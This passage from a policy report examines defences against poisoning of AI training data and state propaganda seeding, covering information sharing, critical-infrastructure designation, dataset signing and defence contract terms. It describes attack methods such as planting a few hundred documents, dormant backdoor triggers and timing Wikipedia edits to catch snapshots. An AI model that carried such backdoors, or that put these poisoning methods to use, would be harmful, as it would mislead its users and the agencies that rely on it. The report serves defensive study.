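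Companies also lost a protected forum for talking with officials in 2025, when DHS disbanded the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Since 2006, the council had let officials and companies meet without following the usual rules on open advisory meetings. DHS has been planning a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. Andersen said the new body would allow groups on particular subjects, which could in principle include training data. In February 2026, officials were still considering liability protection and how public the proceedings should be, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

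Antitrust law is the most awkward obstacle to a shared website list. If competitors agree to exclude certain publishers, those publishers could call it a boycott. The FTC's investigation of NewsGuard concerned this kind of accusation in advertising. Companies would be safer sharing evidence about who runs a site and then deciding separately what to do about it. Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control laws allow companies to share. The new task force is well placed to provide that guidance because the FTC's chairman is helping to lead it.

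### Secrets and mistaken reports

Developers may hesitate to report that they found 4,000 pages from a seeding site, because the number reveals something about their crawlers and filters. A centre could reduce this problem by passing on only the address or the fingerprint. Most recipients don't need to know who found the pages or how many there were.

Government secrecy is a harder problem. An intelligence agency might know from an intercepted message that a foreign ministry pays for a group of websites. It could release the sites' addresses without revealing the message, but developers would have to trust an unexplained government list of publishers to avoid. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. Voluntary information sharing isn't coercion, but an unexplained list from an agency that also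 regulates the company could look like pressure. Officials should therefore attach public evidence wherever they can.

Mistakes could become common if companies relied on software to find suspicious sites. If 1,000 of a million websites were seeding sites, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 950 seeding sites and 9,990 innocent ones. More than nine in ten of its reports would be wrong, so someone would have to check them before other companies acted.

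Some false reports would be deliberate. A government could accuse an exiled newspaper of being a foreign front, or a propagandist could copy a real newspaper's articles onto seeding sites so that fingerprint matching would delete the originals. The newspaper might never find out, because nobody tells publishers when a developer drops them from a corpus. A centre should therefore give each entry an expiry date, notify the publisher unless there is a good reason for secrecy, and let the publisher object.

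### The developers left out

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum can afford their own investigators. Universities and small companies, which depend more on public crawls, usually can't, and they aren't part of the Forum's exchange. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal has a similar gap, because they deliberately focus on the most advanced developers to spare smaller ones the cost of security requirements. That is a good reason to exempt smaller developers from the requirements, but not to leave them out of warnings, which cost very little to receive.

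Other schemes are more open. Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, although officials didn't name them, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-backed group, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the exchange as a way to share intelligence about threats involving AI agents. Either scheme could expand to cover threats to training data, but neither has announced plans to do so.

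If a confidential exchange admitted everyone, an attacker could join as a small developer and learn which triggers others had found. It would be better to publish website lists and fingerprints for everyone and share triggers only with vetted members. Those members should include the builders of public corpora. If FineWeb's team removed a set of poisoned pages, everyone who downloaded the next version would benefit, including developers who had never heard of the attack.

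### Who would identify the campaigns?

A sharing centre is only as good as the information its members bring. In 2025 the US government cut back much of its own work on foreign influence:

| Office | Previous work | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert influence and briefed technology companies | The attorney general disbanded it in February |
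| CISA's election misinformation staff | Helped election officials respond to false stories | CISA put them on leave in February |
| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | The secretary of state closed it in April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated intelligence agencies' work on influence | The director of national intelligence announced in August that it would be wound down, with some functions moving elsewhere |

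The administration argued that some of this work had led to the censorship of Americans. But most of these offices also combined public evidence with intelligence about who gave the orders, which private investigators can't do. That intelligence is missing in the Pravda case. In early 2025, CISA also stopped funding the information-sharing centre for election officials, so a new centre that depended on federal money could disappear just as quickly.

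The cuts also leave fewer people looking for attacks, which weakens a deterrent that Banerjee and Aarne rely on. They consider governments the most likely attackers but think the diplomatic consequences of being caught restrain them.

The US government still has some capacity to gather and share threat information. The Justice Department still publishes the foreign-agent filings that revealed Israel's contracts, although the order that disbanded the FBI task force also limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent registration law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The director of national intelligence could also ask his agencies to look for seeding campaigns and, as a leader of the new task force, pass the results to developers.

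For now, American developers depend heavily on outsiders. VIGINUM, DFRLab, CheckFirst and the American Sunlight Project produced most of the public evidence about the Pravda network. Developers could use that evidence without waiting for an AI-ISAC, and could pay for more of it. A modest fund for investigators who publish in Khmer, Belarusian or Uyghur would probably uncover more seeded text than another confidential forum for companies that work mainly in English.

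## Should training corpora be treated as critical infrastructure?

Training corpora probably shouldn't be legally designated as critical infrastructure. Governments created that status to keep services such as electricity and drinking water running, and planted text doesn't stop anyone from using a corpus. The status could also give officials influence over reference works such as Wikipedia. Some protections that might come with it would be useful, such as signed records of exactly what a dataset contained, but governments can encourage those without the designation.

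### What the status brings in the United States

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that this definition depends on the consequences of losing an asset.

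A dataset could count as a virtual asset, but it would be hard to show that losing one would be debilitating. If Common Crawl's archive disappeared, universities and small companies would lose a major source of text, but developers who had already downloaded it could carry on, and essential services such as hospitals would keep running. Poisoning fits the definition even less well, because planting 250 documents in an archive does not destroy or disable it. However, CISA, which coordinates the system, also uses a list of 55 "national critical functions", whose definition covers corruption as well as disruption.

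The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, from dams to financial services, and assigns an agency to each. The agency assesses the sector's risks and works with companies through councils and information-sharing centres. CISA offers free services such as vulnerability scanning and intrusion monitoring, and has helped election offices respond to incidents. Hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure can get longer sentences.

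Most of the critical infrastructure system is voluntary. Binding duties come from other laws and vary by industry. A 2022 law required CISA to make some companies report cyber incidents, but the rule was still a proposal in March 2026. The draft mainly covers larger organisations, so a small non-profit like Common Crawl would probably be exempt.

AI companies may not need a new designation to get this help, because the information technology sector already includes software developers and the internet. The larger problem is that the help is mostly meant to deal with break-ins. A vulnerability scan might find an unpatched server at Common Crawl, but it wouldn't flag an RT article that the crawler had collected in the normal way.

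CISA is also badly placed to take on new work. In October 2026 it set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing what it does as it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its new strategic plan emphasizes supply chains but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

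### What it brings in the EU

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 imposes firmer duties. It protects "essential services", meaning those crucial for vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Member states had until July 17, 2026, to list the organisations that provide them. To qualify, an organisation must also have its infrastructure in that country, and an incident there must be able to cause serious disruption.

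Listed organisations must assess their risks within nine months, adopt a resilience plan and name a contact person. They must normally report serious incidents within 24 hours of discovering them. Governments must support them, for example with guidance or exercises, and may give them money.

Training corpora don't qualify at present. The directive's list of 11 sectors includes cloud providers and data centres under digital infrastructure, but not datasets or reference works. Even the digital companies on the list are exempt from the duties above, because a separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers them. Another obstacle is that Common Crawl, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Hugging Face, a company that hosts FineWeb and many other datasets, all have their headquarters in the United States. The European Commission has to report by June 2029 on whether to change the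 list of sectors.

### Which corpus would a government protect?

"Training data" could mean several assets with very different owners, and planted text gets into each of them in a different way.

| Asset | Who runs and pays for it | How planted text gets in | Would ordinary security measures help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | A small non-profit | Its crawler saves a public page | Hardly |
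| Wikipedia | A larger non-profit that relies mainly on donations, with volunteer editors | Someone edits an article | A little |
| Dataset hosts such as Hugging Face | Private companies | Someone uploads a poisoned file or takes over an account | Yes, against stolen accounts |
| A developer's private corpus | Companies that spend heavily on computing | Through any of the sources above, or through an insider | Yes, against insiders |

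The usual protections suit private corpora best, particularly the small datasets that developers use in post-training. Hershkovitz warns that an employee or contractor could add poisoned examples directly, and suggests that 3–5% of data labellers, acting together, might be enough to change a model's behaviour. Access controls and staff vetting would reduce that risk, and the EU directive provides for background checks on people in sensitive roles. But the large developers can already afford these measures and have their own reasons to take them. Guarding their data centres would not keep out the state text that their crawlers collect.

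Critical infrastructure rules could be too burdensome for the organisations with the least money. Common Crawl collects billions of pages a month from sites it doesn't control. If each newly discovered propaganda site counted as an incident, its staff might have something to report after every crawl. Vetting would be even harder to apply to Wikipedia, whose volunteers often write under pseudonyms.

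### The national security argument

In a memorandum, Hershkovitz recommends that governments count public datasets, model repositories, cloud platforms and their own AI systems as part of the "national security attack surface", meaning the places where an enemy could get in.

The main reason to treat training corpora as critical infrastructure is that many organisations build on the same datasets and models. An attacker who poisons a popular dataset can reach an intelligence agency without breaking into its network, because the agency downloads the data, or a model trained on it, as part of its normal work. No single organisation is responsible for checking the whole supply chain. Hershkovitz imagines one poisoned model affecting visa screening, emergency response and benefit payments at once. Human checking might not catch the error, since an analyst who looks up a chatbot's answer on Wikipedia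 could be consulting the same corrupted source. And if a backdoor stays dormant until a crisis, the victim can't deter the attacker, because it doesn't know the backdoor is there.

The point about shared components is sound, but the cases in the memorandum don't support its claim that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", at least for pretraining. One case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016 through live conversations. Two others are research demonstrations: the dataset attacks by Carlini and colleagues, and a 2018 study showing how changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The Pravda network is a real campaign, but nobody has shown that its pages changed a model through training.

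The memorandum also overstates how much new models depend on Wikipedia, which makes up a tiny part of newer corpora such as Olmo 3's. The site is still worth protecting because developers may give its articles extra weight, and assistants retrieve its pages.

Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require a record of each dataset's sources when it is first built, rehearse situations in which an AI system gives plausible but wrong answers, and plan on the assumption that some poisoning will get through. The recommendations don't include formally designating training corpora as critical infrastructure, and governments could carry them all out under their existing powers.

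### What happened with elections

In January 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, the US Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. Many state officials objected because they feared federal interference in elections, which the states run. The National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation.

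The designation made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector, with its own coordinating council and information-sharing centre. Election offices received cybersecurity services, security assessments of polling places and classified briefings. By February 2025 the association had become more favourable, and during a federal review of this work it wrote to the secretary of homeland security to praise CISA's help.

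Much of that help was easy to withdraw. In March 2025, the administration cancelled funding for the election centre and its parent organisation, which lost half of its operating budget for the rest of the fiscal year. The same month, DHS disbanded the advisory council behind its confidential meetings with companies, and it didn't propose a replacement until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). The Congressional Research Service still lists elections as a subsector, even though much of the support has ended.

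The precedent shows that a sceptical group can come to value the status, but corpora differ from election systems in important ways. Election offices had voter databases and machines that intruders might break into, a kind of threat CISA knows how to handle. Officials can also check a disputed count against paper ballots, whereas no equivalent check exists for whether a corpus contains a fair selection of articles about Crimea.

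### Influence over reference works

If an agency became responsible for protecting Wikipedia from foreign manipulation, it would have to judge which edits were manipulation. Many of the disputed articles would be about wars, elections and the government itself. An official could flag a Russian campaign to editors, but could also flag an accurate paragraph that embarrassed the government. Editors might find it hard to ignore either request if the same agency was paying for their security.

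Supporters could reply that American sector partnerships are mostly voluntary, as they are for election offices. That can change after a crisis. For years, the Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipeline companies but preferred to cooperate with them. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, and the agency issued binding orders. The energy secretary can also order emergency measures once the government declares a grid emergency.

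Such powers make sense for a pipeline because almost everyone agrees on what a safe pipeline looks like. A power to freeze or restore encyclopedia articles during a war would amount to censorship, and American courts would probably strike it down. Informal pressure would be harder to challenge. The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news, shows that an agency can put heavy pressure on such an organisation without ordering it to change a rating.

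### Where would the protected area end?

American officials have already had trouble deciding which infrastructure counts as critical. Their national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. Congress then demanded a more selective list. That list had 1,404 entries by 2021, but CISA and others told government auditors it was of little use.

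Deciding what counts as a single asset would be even harder for training corpora. Common Crawl could count as one asset or as more than a hundred separate crawls. To keep planted text out, officials would have to look beyond the corpus to the websites the crawler visits. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would arrive through ordinary blogs and local newspapers, so protecting the corpus from them would mean supervising comment sections across the web.

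A narrower approach would regulate how organizations in critical sectors use AI. Regulators in sectors already considered critical could require hospitals, power companies and government offices to test any model that makes important decisions, whatever its training data, and to be able to operate without that model. This would protect patients better than designating Common Crawl as critical infrastructure, because the same tests could catch problems caused by a poisoned corpus, a bad post-training dataset or an ordinary mistake.

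This fits a wider change among American infrastructure planners, who since the early 2010s have put more emphasis on resilience, or making a system less dependent on any single part. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) urges policymakers to look beyond chatbots' training data to data for uses such as transport safety and drug discovery, and to check whether they have applied existing security practices before inventing new ones.

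### Signed and archived snapshots

In May 2025, American security agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued non-binding joint guidance on AI data security with their counterparts in Australia, Britain and New Zealand. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends that dataset builders use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. A dataset's builder would publish a list of hashes, one for each file, and sign it with a private digital key to show that the list came from them. A developer who downloaded the files could recalculate the hashes and discard any file whose hash didn't match the list.

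Signing a dataset is a good defence against someone who alters it after publication, for example through an expired domain. It wouldn't remove text that was already propaganda when the crawler saved it. A signed copy of an RT article would only prove that nobody had changed RT's wording.

Archived snapshots would still help investigators. If a tester discovered a trigger phrase years after training, developers could search the exact files they had used, even if someone had since deleted the poisoned pages.

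Wikipedia needs a different precaution because it publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, so that the false text gets into the snapshot before an editor removes it. The agencies suggest copying articles in a random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

Randomising could make a large difference. Suppose editors remove a false claim after an hour, and the copying program could reach the article at any moment in a 15-day period. The chance of capturing the claim would be:

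P(captured) = 1 hour ÷ 360 hours ≈ 0.3%

With a predictable schedule, the chance of a malicious edit getting into the snapshot could be close to 100%. But a subtle edit that stayed up for the full 15 days would get in whether or not the schedule was predictable. The agencies acknowledge this weakness, since both of their suggestions depend on editors spotting the malicious edit.

### The harder case of web crawls

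The same guidance is much less useful for collections like Common Crawl. The agencies admit that nobody reviews the pages and that there is no trusted original to compare them with. Their main suggestion is consensus, which means trusting information only if it appears on many websites.

Requiring a claim to appear on several websites could stop an attacker who controls one site, but it would help seeding operations such as the Pravda network, which repeat the same claims on many sites. Their claims would look well supported, while an accurate report in a single Belarusian newspaper would fail the test. Developers would have to count independent publishers instead, which requires knowing who runs each site.

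The agencies also suggest outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't stop a simple backdoor. More data is a better remedy for slanted political answers, provided it covers the disputed subject.

The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. Large companies could cope with that advice, but many university teams and builders of models for small languages would have almost nothing left to train on.

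### Paying for screening

Governments could also help those smaller developers by paying the builders of open corpora to screen text before releasing it. This would cost relatively little in the languages where the need is greatest. FineWeb2 has about 30,000 Uyghur pages from state media. At half a minute per page, one person could read them in about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. Reading all 166,000 Uyghur pages at that speed would take about 1,400 hours. The 636 million Chinese pages would take more than 5 million hours, so reviewers could read only a sample.

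A reviewer can recognise a Xinhua article or a page of spam in half a minute but cannot check a disputed claim that quickly, so reviewers could label each page's publisher and subject and leave developers to decide what to remove. This would also limit the funder's influence. A research council with independent reviewers would be a safer funder than a security agency, and a grant covering several years would be harder to cancel suddenly than the election centre's funding was.

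### Terms in defence contracts

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can ask for more than an ordinary regulator can, because they can buy from another supplier. The joint guidance, which covers defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of "known compromised data".

A contract could require the details that public summaries seldom give, such as the Common Crawl versions and blocklists the supplier used. It could also add further duties:

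- The supplier keeps copies of the public datasets it used, with their hashes.
- It tells the customer if it later finds planted text in the corpus.
- It lets the customer test the model, including in the languages of likely adversaries.

These terms might also benefit the public. Pretraining is expensive, so a supplier would be unlikely to build a separate base model for one customer. Proper records kept for a defence ministry would probably also cover the model behind the supplier's public chatbot, even if nobody outside the ministry could read them.

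Procurement also has limits. Hershkovitz warns against treating contaminated data as only a procurement issue, because the damage can spread through datasets and models that people download for free without a contract. If contract terms were too demanding, a large developer might turn down the work, and a small one might be unable to comply.

A certificate could also be nearly worthless, because a supplier that had barely looked for planted text could truthfully say that it knew of none. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe a reliable way to filter web-scale data, but they say providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply evidence that those methods work. A defence buyer could make that evidence a condition of payment, for example by asking the supplier to plant harmless test documents in a copy of its raw data and report how many its filters caught.
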